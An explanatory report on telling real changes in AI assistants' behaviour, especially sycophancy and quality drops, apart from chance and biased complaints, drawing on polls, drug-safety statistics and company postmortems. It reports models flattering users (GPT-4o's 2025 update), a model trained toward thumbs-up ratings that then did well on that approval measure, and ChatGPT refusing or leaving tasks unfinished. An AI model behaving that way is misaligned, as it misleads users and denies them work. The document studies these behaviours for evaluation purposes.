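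A news story about a flattering assistant could change both what Ana reports and what she perceives. She might post about flattery she had previously ignored. She might also start to read ordinary politeness as flattery, and so see a bad run in conversations that would not have bothered her the week before.

### A poll of Gemini users

In the fall of 2026, Reddit users complained that Google's Gemini was getting "dumber". The technology site Android Authority then asked its readers whether Gemini had gotten worse in recent months. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reports that readers cast more than 1,200 votes, over 60% of them for yes. Just under 20% were for no, 14.6% were from readers who were unsure, and 5.6% were from readers who did not use Gemini. Among those who used it, just under 65% said it was worse.

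These readers chose to vote, and someone annoyed with Gemini has more reason to click on such a question, so the margin of error of about three percentage points for 1,200 randomly chosen people doesn't apply. If annoyed readers were three times as likely to vote as other Gemini users, 65% of the votes would mean that about 38% of the readers who use Gemini were annoyed. If they were ten times as likely, the share would be about 16%. A larger poll of the same kind would have the same problem, but a random sample of 400 users would give the true share to within about five points if nearly all answered.

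The poll also didn't let users say that Gemini had improved, even though chance produces apparent changes in both directions. If users with a constant 20% chance of a bad answer compare their last ten conversations with the ten before, 39% will find the recent ones worse, 39% will find them better, and 22% will see no difference. A poll with a "better" option could show whether "worse" votes outnumbered "better" votes by more than chance would explain.

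Dislike of Google does not explain the result well. Android Authority's *Survey says the gulf between ChatGPT and Gemini is wider than ever* reports another 2026 poll, in which almost three-quarters of more than 2,000 votes favored Gemini over ChatGPT. But readers of a site about Android phones are not typical Gemini users, and they may use it mostly through particular products. Walker notes that Google offers Gemini in many services and that it may work well for some people and badly for others.

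The poll therefore shows that more than 700 readers thought Gemini had become worse. That is a good reason for Google to test Gemini, but the poll doesn't measure how many users experienced a decline or provide evidence of what caused one.

### When people judge the same answer differently

Complaints depend on users' standards as well as on the assistant's behavior. Suppose the assistant behaves identically toward everyone, but half the users are strict and see sycophancy in 30% of conversations, while the other half are relaxed and see it in 10%. The average is still 20%, but about 15% of the strict users perceive a bad run, compared with 0.2% of the relaxed ones. A million users would then produce about 760 complaints, nearly all from strict users, instead of the 330 expected if everyone saw sycophancy in 20% of conversations. The strict users would go on complaining, so repeated observations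 could correctly rule out luck as the cause of the difference, but could not establish that the assistant behaves differently toward them.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* suggests why people's standards differ. Across three studies, 877 participants read conversations between a person and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. Their ratings of sycophancy fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. Participants tended to like chatbots that seemed excited and dislike those that seemed obsequious, and their reactions to uncritical agreement were mixed. Chatbots that seemed more sycophantic also seemed more empathetic. Ben could therefore praise an answer as warm while Ana calls it sycophantic, each responding to a real quality of the answer.

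Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people answers to descriptions of personal or work conflicts. Each answer had one of five levels of support for the user, from critical to gushing. On average, people saw the more supportive answers as more sycophantic, as intended, but they trusted the assistant most and thought it most competent at intermediate levels. A move from critical to mildly supportive would please many users even as it made the assistant seem more sycophantic. But these averages don't show where each person's threshold for complaining lies, and two people can agree that one answer is more flattering than another but disagree about which is flattering enough to complain about.

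Even people who apply written rules disagree about how to judge a model's behavior. In the test with 38 students' contexts, Jain and colleagues asked human graders only whether an answer suggested that the user had done something wrong. Pairs of graders still disagreed about a quarter of the time. Trained raters in *FIGS* (2026) scored the severity of sycophancy on a four-point scale. They gave the same score only a little over half the time, but were within one point of each other in 91.9% of cases. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three people classified 48 conversations as sycophantic, not sycophantic or indeterminate, and pairs of them agreed 86.1% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67. Ordinary users have no shared rules, so they probably disagree more.

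An evaluator can separate differences in users' standards from differences in the assistant's behavior by having several people rate the same conversations. With permission, the evaluator would collect conversations from Ana, Ben and other users, remove names, and ask these users and some strangers to rate every conversation in random order. Suppose Ana finds sycophancy in 45% of her own conversations and 40% of Ben's, while Ben finds it in 15% of Ana's and 12% of his own. Most of the difference in their reports then comes from their standards. If everyone found far more sycophancy in Ana's conversations than in Ben's, the difference would come mainly from the assistant's behavior.

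Raters should see some conversations twice, perhaps a week apart, so that the evaluator can measure each rater's consistency. Ana knows that her draft was poor, but a stranger may not, and may therefore accept praise that Ana correctly recognizes as false. Adding more raters can't fix this problem, but giving them the draft and an independent assessment of it would help.

### How much should a report change an evaluator's mind?

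A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if there is a real cause / probability of the evidence if there is only luck

Multiplying the earlier odds of a real cause by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 favors luck. The table compares luck, with a 20% chance of sycophancy everywhere, with three possible real causes:

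| Evidence | Probability if real | Probability if luck | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who complained has five or more sycophantic conversations in the next ten (real rate 50%) | 62% | 3.3% | 19 |
| The same user has fewer than five (real rate 50%) | 38% | 97% | 0.4 |
| Eight of 20 complaints come from a version that handles 10% of conversations (real share 40%) | 18% | 0.04% | 500 |
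| Exact reruns of a posted example are sycophantic 15 times out of 20 (real rate 75%) | 20% | 0.00002% | 1.2 million |

If a problem recurs for the same user, the later conversations are new evidence. Suppose an engineer believes that one complaint in 20 has a real cause. A second bad run for the same user would raise that complaint's chance of having a real cause to one in two. It would not identify the cause, which could simply be that the user has a low threshold for what counts as flattery.

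The ratio of 500 for clustering holds only if the evaluator suspected that version before looking at the complaints. If the evaluator searched 20 features, such as country, device and app version, and reported only the most striking, a fairer ratio would be about 500/20, or 25. The 40% share would also have to come from a source other than these 20 complaints.

Clustering of complaints by date is weaker evidence of a faulty update than it seems, because publicity may be just as likely to produce many complaints at once. If so, the date doesn't favor either explanation. Clustering by something users can't see is much better evidence. If the complaints come mostly from people whose requests went to one group of servers, and none of them knew which servers they used, a news story can't easily explain the pattern.

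Agreement between users adds evidence only if they reached their views separately. If a single report has a likelihood ratio of 3, two independent ones have a ratio of 9, and ten have a ratio of about 59,000. If nine of the ten users repeat what the first one wrote, the ratio stays at 3. Reports sent through a private feedback form, or posted before a story became popular, are therefore stronger evidence than replies in a long thread. Reports are also stronger evidence if people independently describe the same unusual detail, such as an odd phrase, since shared annoyance would not produce it.

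The Gemini poll is weak evidence by this measure. Many readers would probably have voted "worse" after weeks of critical threads even if Gemini had not changed, so the poll's likelihood ratio is probably not far above 1.

### When one case outweighs thousands of impressions

A reproducible example has a high ratio in the table because the evaluator can rerun it 20 times, however extreme the original answer was. Nogueira and colleagues describe screenshots and everyday impressions as suggestive, but not as measurements. If a screenshot includes the full text, the settings and the model version, someone can turn it into a measurement by rerunning the exchange.

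*Gemini 3.0 is a major downgrade*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, gives some evidence that two versions of Gemini differ. The user asked both versions to delete one section of code and leave another alone. Version 2.5 succeeded on its first attempt, and version 3.0 failed five times in a row. If both versions had the same chance of success, the probability of this pattern would be at most 6.7%, so the likelihood ratio in favor of a real difference could be as high as 15. It may be lower, because repeated attempts within one conversation can influence one another. People who saw the opposite result also had little reason to post under that title. Running each version 20 times in new conversations would show whether they differ on this task.

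Drug safety has a similar test called *rechallenge*, in which a patient whose side effect went away after stopping a drug takes the drug again. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* counts the side effect's return among the strongest evidence that the drug caused it. Recovery after stopping the drug is weaker evidence, because some symptoms come and go by themselves. For Ana's assistant, the equivalent is to switch the memory off, see whether the flattery stops, then switch the memory back on and see whether the flattery returns.

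One reproducible case is stronger evidence than thousands of impressions for the claim that a behavior exists under particular conditions. The case needs a complete record of those conditions, enough reruns to rule out chance, and a comparison that changes only the suspected cause. If Ana's prompt produces flattery with every user's context, for example, the case shows a problem with the prompt rather than special treatment of Ana. Even a convincing case can't show how many users are affected. Measuring that requires a count of everyone who could have encountered the behavior, which thousands of impressions don't provide either.

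### How drug-safety monitoring uses voluntary reports

Medicine has used this kind of evidence for decades. Doctors and patients send regulators reports of suspected side effects, but nobody knows how many people took each drug without trouble. Analysts therefore check whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes the main methods.

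The reporting odds ratio needs only four counts. Here they are for invented complaints about an assistant:

| | About sycophancy | About anything else |
|---|---|---|
| New version | 80 | 320 |
| Older versions | 160 | 1,440 |

The odds that a complaint is about sycophancy are 80/320 = 0.25 for the new version and 160/1,440 = 0.11 for the older ones. The reporting odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 2.25, with a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 3.0. Drug-safety analysts commonly flag a combination of drug and side effect for review if the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least three reports.

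If the new version attracts twice as many complaints of every sort, because it has more users or more publicity, both numbers in its row double and this ratio stays at 2.25. But if a news story doubles only the complaints about sycophancy in the new version, the ratio rises to 4.5. It also rises to 4.5 if fixing unrelated bugs halves the other complaints about that version, even though its sycophancy hasn't changed.

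Ratios based on very few reports are unstable. To deal with this, the statistician William DuMouchel divided the observed number of reports for each pair of drug and side effect by an expected number, then applied partial pooling to the ratios. In the example, 12% of all complaints are about sycophancy, so the 400 complaints about the new version should include 48 about sycophancy if that version is no different. They include 80, which is 1.67 times as many.

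In a simplified version of DuMouchel's method, the true ratios follow a single gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers, and the estimate is

estimated ratio = (α + observed) / (β + expected)

where α and β describe the distribution. If both are 2, a combination with two reports and 0.1 expected has an estimated ratio of 1.9, while one with 200 reports and 10 expected has an estimated ratio of 16.8. The observed ratio is 20 in both cases. The full method combines two gamma distributions, and analysts often flag a combination only if the lower limit of its estimated ratio is at least 2.

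Shrinkage reduces false alarms from small numbers, but it can't correct for who chose to report. Cutroneo and colleagues list several further problems:

- Media attention or an official warning can stimulate reports. In France, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*, reports of a type of muscle breakdown more than doubled after a 2001 warning.
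- A well-known side effect can fill the database and hide a rare one, which analysts call masking.
- Several people may report the same case, and removing duplicates is never perfect.
- Patients may have had a high risk before they took the drug, because of the illness it treats.

Cutroneo and colleagues conclude that these ratios can suggest a hypothesis but can't measure risk or rank drugs by safety. Experts have to read the individual reports and look for other evidence before treating an association as real. A low ratio doesn't prove that a drug is safe, because it may only mean that people rarely report the problem.

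### What carries over to AI

An AI company can use the same calculations to decide which complaints to investigate first. It would help to remove duplicates, shrink estimates based on small counts, read individual cases and check whether a rise in complaints began before or after a news story. But AI complaints lack some of the conditions that make drug monitoring workable. A tablet has a known composition, whereas a provider can change an assistant without renaming it. There is also no agreed definition of sycophancy comparable to the entries in the standard dictionary of medical events that drug regulators use. And because a few assistants have most of the users, complaints about one of them can dominate the expected counts for all the others.

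AI companies also have an advantage because they can count conversations. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* explains that DuMouchel's method normally calculates expected counts from the reports themselves, but can use real exposure when health insurance records show who took a drug. A company could calculate the expected number of complaints for each version from how many conversations it handled. This would account for differences in how much each version was used, but not for publicity that led more people to complain.

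*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found that public databases of AI incidents do not contain activity logs or details of the system and its tools. Outside evaluators usually lack this information, so they can rarely rerun a reported failure or work out how many similar conversations went well.

### Attempts to find a denominator

Several recent studies try to relate AI incidents to the amount of use. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes how often people report harm, how much they use a system, and how often each use causes harm. They recommend stating who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm and what period is covered, then estimating exposure and harm separately.

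Mengesha and colleagues' main example is conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. In a public incident database, matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers estimate that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations of this kind rose from 4 million to 12 million. By these estimates, the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%.

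Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying total conversations by the share of undesired answers that OpenAI's models gave in difficult test conversations. The estimated fall in harm per conversation therefore comes entirely from OpenAI's tests, which may not represent ordinary conversations or other companies' chatbots. When the researchers allowed for rough uncertainty in their estimates, they found only a 59% probability that exposure was rising while harm per conversation was falling.

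Self-driving cars offer a better check, because companies testing them in California must report every collision and the distance they drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these mandatory reports with incidents in a database drawn largely from news coverage. The monthly counts were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, or 0.20 after allowing for delays in news coverage. Companies reported at least one collision every month, but the database recorded no incidents in more than half of the months.

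The number of incidents in the news database stayed roughly level. Dividing it by distance driven suggested a falling rate, but the decline was small enough to be chance (p = 0.27). Dividing by distance can correct for growth in driving, but not for collisions that journalists never covered.

The effect of news coverage may also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares an index of AI incidents with AI use, warns that public attention can grow with use and inflate the number of reports, but that journalists may stop covering failures once they seem routine. The ratio of incidents to use could therefore rise or fall even if the behavior of AI systems did not change.

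New reporting laws will probably not fill the gap for a behavior like flattery. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls adverse event reporting a critical first step toward assessing what AI regulation achieves. But Mengesha and colleagues note that the European Union's rules cover only serious incidents, and that California's cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, with no requirement to publish the reports. An assistant that flattered one user in ten in half of their conversations would normally fall outside both sets of rules.

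## What did companies find when they investigated waves of complaints?

A company that receives many complaints can look up facts that its users can't see, such as which server answered each request and which version of the software each person was running. In two investigations, Anthropic used such facts to establish that Claude really had worked worse for some people than for others, although the company's initial checks had found nothing.

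### Misrouted requests at Anthropic in 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse, while others saw no change. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models. The early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic began to investigate only in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent.

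One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. The other faults put odd characters or broken code into some answers and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so a fault can affect some requests but not identical ones.

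According to Anthropic, the routing bug began on August 5 and at first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

An invented example shows why the early reports looked like noise. Suppose 5% of normal answers and 50% of misrouted ones are bad. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall share of bad answers rises only from 5% to 5.4%. To detect that rise reliably, an evaluator would need about 59,000 answers from before the bug began and as many from after. If 16% are misrouted, the share rises to 12.2%, and about 230 answers from each period would be enough. An engineer who already suspected the servers could compare them directly and detect the difference between 5% and 50% with about 20 answers from each kind of server.

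The misrouting also differed greatly between deployments. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock but affected fewer than four requests in a million on Google's Vertex AI. Suppose Ana used Claude directly and Ben used it through an employer with a Vertex AI account. She could have had a week of bad responses while he had almost no chance of encountering the bug, and their different reports about the same model would both be accurate.

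Some users suspected Anthropic of secretly cutting quality to save computing power. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. It attributed the complaints to the bugs and gave dates and affected models, but outsiders can't check the server records behind this explanation. Its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping the company identify and isolate the bugs.

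### Why it matters whether failures stick

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too.

Suppose 1% of all requests fail and 1,000 users make 100 requests each. If every request fails or succeeds independently, 63% of users see at least one failure, but only about 0.3% see five or more. At the other extreme, failures stick to users completely, so 1% of users see nothing but failures and the rest see none. Between these lies a case where a failed request has a 90% chance of being followed by another failure. The average is 1% in all three:

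| How failures occur | Users with no failures | Users with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 366 | 3 |
| In runs, with a 90% chance that a failure continues | 896 | 68 |
| Always to the same 1% of users | 990 | 10 |

Most users would have a minor annoyance to report if failures were independent. But if failures came in runs, about nine users in ten would have nothing to report. They would probably doubt the others, some of whom would have lost an afternoon's work.

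As in the memory feature example, all users in the middle row have the same underlying rate, and the differences between their records would fade over time. For a while, though, one person's requests go to a faulty server and another's don't, so the differences are more than bad luck with individual answers. A user who tries the same prompt five times in one conversation may get five poor answers and conclude that the model itself has become worse. Trying again in new conversations is a better test, although it won't help if the account's requests keep going to the same server.

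The 30% figure can't show how unevenly the failures were spread across users. Even if every request had the same independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent only about 44 requests would have had a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. Finding out how many people had a seriously bad experience would require the number of misrouted requests for each user.

### Three product changes on three schedules

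In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained for about six weeks that its quality was declining. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the problems varied widely depending on when people used the tool and which features they relied on. These differences might suggest that the complaints arose by chance, since one fault that affected everyone should produce similar complaints.

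Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that there were three separate causes, all in the software around the models:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it released a change meant to delete the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion happen again at every later turn, so the model kept losing track of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
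- On April 16, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. It removed the instruction on April 20.

The combination of faults that a user could meet therefore changed from week to week:

| Dates in 2026 | Changes in effect |
|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Lower effort |
| March 26 to April 6 | Lower effort and lost reasoning |
| April 7 to 9 | Lost reasoning |
| April 10 to 15 | None |
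| April 16 to 19 | Length limit |

A user who keeps the default settings and often returns to a session after lunch could have had at least one of the problems on 41 of these 47 days. A user who sets the effort to high and finishes each session in one sitting could have had a problem on only four. A developer who used the same models through Anthropic's developer interface would have had none, because the changes did not affect that interface. These differences between users are real and come from their habits and the product they use.

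If these three changes caused most of the trouble, the table implies that new problems became rarer between April 10 and 15, at least among people who had installed the update. Someone with dated complaints could check this. If complaints stayed just as common in those days, that would suggest another cause, or that users were still angry about earlier weeks.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problems

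Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March. It says that at first the reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation, and that neither its employees' use of Claude Code nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Each change had escaped notice for a different reason.

Anthropic tested the lower effort setting before releasing it and found that medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, which it judged a good trade. Many users disagreed. Most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, so they continued to get less reasoning than before. That reduction is enough to explain why they found the tool less intelligent, without any role for chance, but the dispute was also partly about what users wanted.

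The reasoning bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. An evaluator who ran 10,000 tasks, each in a new session, would never have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments made it even harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

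By deleting the reasoning, this bug also prevented the system from reusing stored computations. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Disappointment with an assistant's answers would not by itself make a user's quota run out sooner, so a technical fault is considerably more likely when the same people report both forgetfulness and unusually fast quota use.

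The length limit passed several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the limit.

A drop of that size is hard to see. If a model normally completes 80% of its tasks and the instruction lowers this to 77%, a user with 100 tasks can expect 23 failures instead of 20, but chance alone typically moves the count by four. A test with different tasks for each version of the prompt would need about 2,900 tasks per version to detect the drop reliably. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number needed, because the difficulty of each task cancels out. If the two versions' results differed on 11% of tasks, as two attempts by GPT-4.1 did in the programming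 study, about 950 tasks would be enough.

The damage may have been smaller than 3%, since that figure comes from one evaluation that stood out among several. The result was still a good reason to delete the sentence from the prompt, because doing so takes almost no effort. It is weaker evidence that the sentence caused many of the complaints, and the users who noticed a difference may have had tasks on which the sentence did more harm.

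Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the problems because people sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples. It also plans to have more employees use the exact public version of Claude Code. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) concludes that the many complaints were based on real problems and that the models themselves did not cause them.

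Complaints about Opus 4.7 continued into May, according to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. Its examples are social media posts with about 400 to 1,600 views, and none includes a repeated test. The complaints could reflect another fault, ordinary bad luck or a suspicion that seemed more believable because of the earlier faults.

### A change that reached everyone

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and by April 27 the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

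The chance of sycophancy had risen across the whole service, so the main difference in this case was between two dates. Users can notice a general rise much more easily than a fault that affects a few of them. If the chance of sycophancy in each conversation rises from 20% to 40% for everyone, the share of users who see it in at least five of ten conversations rises from 3.3% to 37%. Users who compare their experiences will then mostly agree.

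OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, before release, the update generally looked good in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions. It also looked good in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new model with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the positive results. Its release process had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

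A well-run A/B test is good at ruling out chance, but the weakness of this one was that OpenAI measured whether people liked the answers. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 8% of flattering answers and 6% of other answers. If an update raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 30%, the share of all answers that get a thumbs-up rises from 6.2% to 6.6%. With 100,000 answers in each group, chance would rarely produce such a difference. The company would correctly conclude that users liked the new model more, and a larger test would only make it more confident of that.

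A much smaller test of the right behavior would have been more useful. If the rate of sycophancy doubled from 20% to 40%, a tester who checked 50 conversations would expect to find 20 sycophantic ones instead of 10, and that count typically varies by only about three by chance. The experts who thought the model felt wrong may have been reacting to a difference of this kind, but nobody had asked them to count it. Several were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

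OpenAI's early explanation for the update's behavior was that several changes had each looked beneficial separately but combined badly. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, the company had partly trained the model to do well on the kind of measure it then used to approve the release.

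OpenAI also said that users' stored memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory broadly increased it. Both can be true, because memory could raise the rate of sycophancy for some users and lower it for others while leaving the average unchanged, as memory profiles may have done for GPT 5.1 in the replay test with 38 people. OpenAI gave no figures for users with memory on and off, so its account doesn't show how much people's experiences of the update differed.

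### Faults and open questions in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, early praise gave way to complaints that the model had become less intelligent. On September 12, Tibo, the product lead for OpenAI's programming agent Codex, announced that the company had found and fixed several faults, according to a Chinese news report, 财闻's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026).

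Some skills, which are reusable instructions for an agent, switched on too often or kept Astra from checking its own work because their writers had designed them for earlier models. An optional experiment with how the system managed earlier text could make the model stop too soon or reply to old messages. Tibo estimated that this affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users. OpenAI also removed some misconfigured engines (parts of the serving system) that had measurably lowered quality for the small share of traffic they handled.

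Each of these faults would create real differences between users. Someone with many old skills would have more trouble than a newcomer, and someone who had joined the experiment could have a problem no one else could reproduce. The engines resemble Anthropic's misrouted servers, but 财闻's summary doesn't say what share of traffic went through them, how much worse the answers were, or when the fault began. It therefore confirms that some complaints could have had a technical cause, but doesn't show how many did.

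The complaints continued, and three days later a Chinese technology report, 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), described forum posts claiming that Chinese-speaking users had suffered most and that the service had sent many of them to weaker models. Users elsewhere also had trouble connecting. The report attributes the problems to a shortage of computing power but offers no measurements. OpenAI released another app update that day, and some users said it helped only partly. None of the faults Tibo listed is specific to China or the Chinese language.

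快科技 recommends a web page where users can check whether they are really getting Astra. The user gives the model three random challenges from the page and pastes the answers back in. The check relies on language models being poor at producing random numbers. Each model tends to favor particular numbers, so the answers may show which model wrote them.

This is better than judging the quality of one answer, but its value depends on how often the page is wrong. Suppose the service sends 20 of 1,000 users to a weaker model, and the page identifies the model correctly 95% of the time. It would flag 19 of those 20 users, along with 49 people who were getting Astra, so only 28% of its warnings would be correct. If each user repeated the test three times and counted only three warnings in a row, about 17 of the 20 would still qualify and almost nobody else would. Repeating the test helps only if the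 page's mistakes are independent. If a custom instruction changed the numbers the model chose, the same mistake would recur every time.

Even a perfect test of this kind would detect only a switch to another model, and could miss a misconfigured engine running the correct model. It also wouldn't explain why Chinese-speaking users were having more trouble, since their language, their location and the servers they reach tend to go together. Sending the same requests in Chinese and English from accounts in several countries would help separate these factors.

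### Two disputes over GPT-4 in 2023

Users had made similar complaints about GPT-4 in the summer of 2023. *Here's why people think GPT-4 might be getting dumber over time* quotes Peter Welinder, an OpenAI executive, who denied that the model had become worse and suggested that people notice more problems when they use it more heavily.

Arithmetic supports part of Welinder's hypothesis. If 2% of conversations contain a serious mistake, a person with ten conversations has an 18% chance of having seen one, and a person with 100 has an 87% chance. Many people would therefore see their first serious mistake some time after they started using the model, even if nothing had changed. But the proportion of bad conversations would stay at 2%, so the hypothesis can't explain a rise in that proportion among users whose tasks and standards have stayed the same.

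Researchers found that GPT-4's answers had changed. In one of their tests, the later version wrongly said that 17,077 is not a prime number and did not explain its reasoning. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the test used only prime numbers, so a model could get full marks by always guessing "yes", or none by always guessing "no", without checking any of the numbers. The change was much too large to be due to chance, but it did not show that the model had become worse at mathematics.

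In December 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, refusing tasks or leaving code for them to finish. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints but said it had not updated the model since November 11 and that any change was unintentional. If the model did not change, a real decline is less likely but still possible, since other parts of the deployment may have changed.

One popular theory was that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December. The developer Rob Lynch tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 477 times with a date in May and 477 times with a date in December. The December answers were about 5% shorter, a difference that chance would almost never produce in a sample of that size. The researcher Ian Arawjo then tried to reproduce the effect but could not.

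A small test that fails to repeat a result is only weak evidence against it. Judging by the size and significance of Lynch's result, a repeat with 80 answers for each date would miss a real effect of that size more than 40% of the time. But Lynch's result came from one task, and the date might have had no effect on others. A slightly shorter answer may also be just as complete. OpenAI released a new version in January 2024 that it said was meant to reduce laziness, but it did not publish a cause. The complaints may have had several causes, and the public tests were too narrow to show whether the decline was real.

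### Which investigations reach the public

A company has more to announce when it finds a fault than when it finds none. Suppose companies investigate 100 waves of complaints, and 30 have a technical cause. If they publish 80% of the investigations that find a cause and 10% of those that don't, the public sees 24 that found a cause and 7 that didn't. Readers would think 77% of waves have a technical cause, when the true share is 30%.

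It is also hard to know what to conclude when a company publishes no report. At these publication rates, only about 9% of the waves without a published report would have a technical cause. But if companies published only 30% of the faults they found, that share would be 25%, close to the 30% an observer would have assumed anyway.

Finding a fault does not prove that it caused the complaints, because large services have faults all the time. If a small new fault appears once a month on average, engineers who look back over six weeks have about a 75% chance of finding one, even when publicity alone caused the complaints. A convincing explanation has to match the dates, the people affected and the symptoms, and the problem should stop when the company fixes the fault. Anthropic's account of the reasoning bug is strong because it explains both the forgetfulness and the draining quotas, and says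 which sessions could have had them. The account of Astra's misconfigured engines is weaker because, without dates or traffic figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which complaints the misconfiguration explains.

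## How should an evaluation be designed to detect real differences between users?

An evaluator with a fixed number of conversations must choose between more users and more conversations per user. The best choice depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure the average rate of sycophancy, the variance between users, or the share of users who encounter sycophancy dangerously often.

### Dividing up 400 conversations

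An evaluator who can run 400 conversations should take one from each of 400 users to measure the average rate, but measuring the variance between users requires more than one conversation per user. Suppose the average rate is 20% and the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.05, near the top of the range in the replay test with 38 people. The evaluator could test 200 users twice, 40 users ten times or ten users 40 times.

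A standard test compares two quantities called mean squares. One is the variance of users' observed rates multiplied by n, the number of conversations per user. The other is the variance within users' records. If all users have the same underlying rate, both estimate the same thing and their ratio is close to 1. If users differ, the ratio of their expected values is

1 + nρ/(1 − ρ)

Power is the chance that the test detects the difference, and an evaluator can find it by simulation. A computer generates thousands of sets of records from the beta-binomial model and counts how often the ratio exceeds the level that users with equal rates would exceed only 5% of the time. Power should come out close to these values:

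| Users × conversations | Ratio of mean squares | Power | Standard error of the average rate | Chance of missing a group of one user in 20 entirely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 2 | 1.11 | 18% | 2.0 points | under 0.01% |
| 40 × 10 | 1.53 | 55% | 2.4 points | 13% |
| 10 × 40 | 3.11 | 78% | 3.4 points | 60% |

Testing ten users with 40 conversations each gives the best chance of detecting real differences, because 40 conversations average out most of the random variation in each user's results. But the result then depends heavily on which ten users the evaluator picked. If one user in 20 has a serious problem, a sample of ten will probably include no one who has it.

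The ten long records also don't measure ρ any better than the 40 shorter ones, since the standard error of the estimate is about 0.033 in both designs. The estimate is most precise with about 1/ρ conversations per user, which here means 20 users with 20 conversations each, but that lowers the standard error only to 0.031. For most purposes, 40 users with ten conversations each is the best of the three designs, although it would miss the difference almost half the time. Testing 80 users ten times each would raise the power to about 80%.

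An evaluator needs many users, and many conversations with each, to measure the share of users above a harmful rate. Suppose one user in 20 has an underlying sycophancy rate of 50% and the rest have a rate of 20%. If the evaluator flags everyone with at least 14 sycophantic conversations out of 40, about 2% of each group will be misclassified. Testing 200 users this way takes 8,000 conversations and would flag about ten users with the 50% rate and four with the 20% rate.

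Testing in two stages takes fewer conversations. The evaluator first runs ten conversations per user and keeps everyone with three or more sycophantic ones, about 71 people. The evaluator then runs 40 new conversations for each of them and uses only the new ones to decide whom to flag. This takes about 4,800 conversations in total and flags about nine users who have the problem and one who doesn't.

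### How many repeats are worth paying for?

Recruiting a user usually costs much more than running another conversation. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the number of repeats that measures an average most precisely on a fixed budget:

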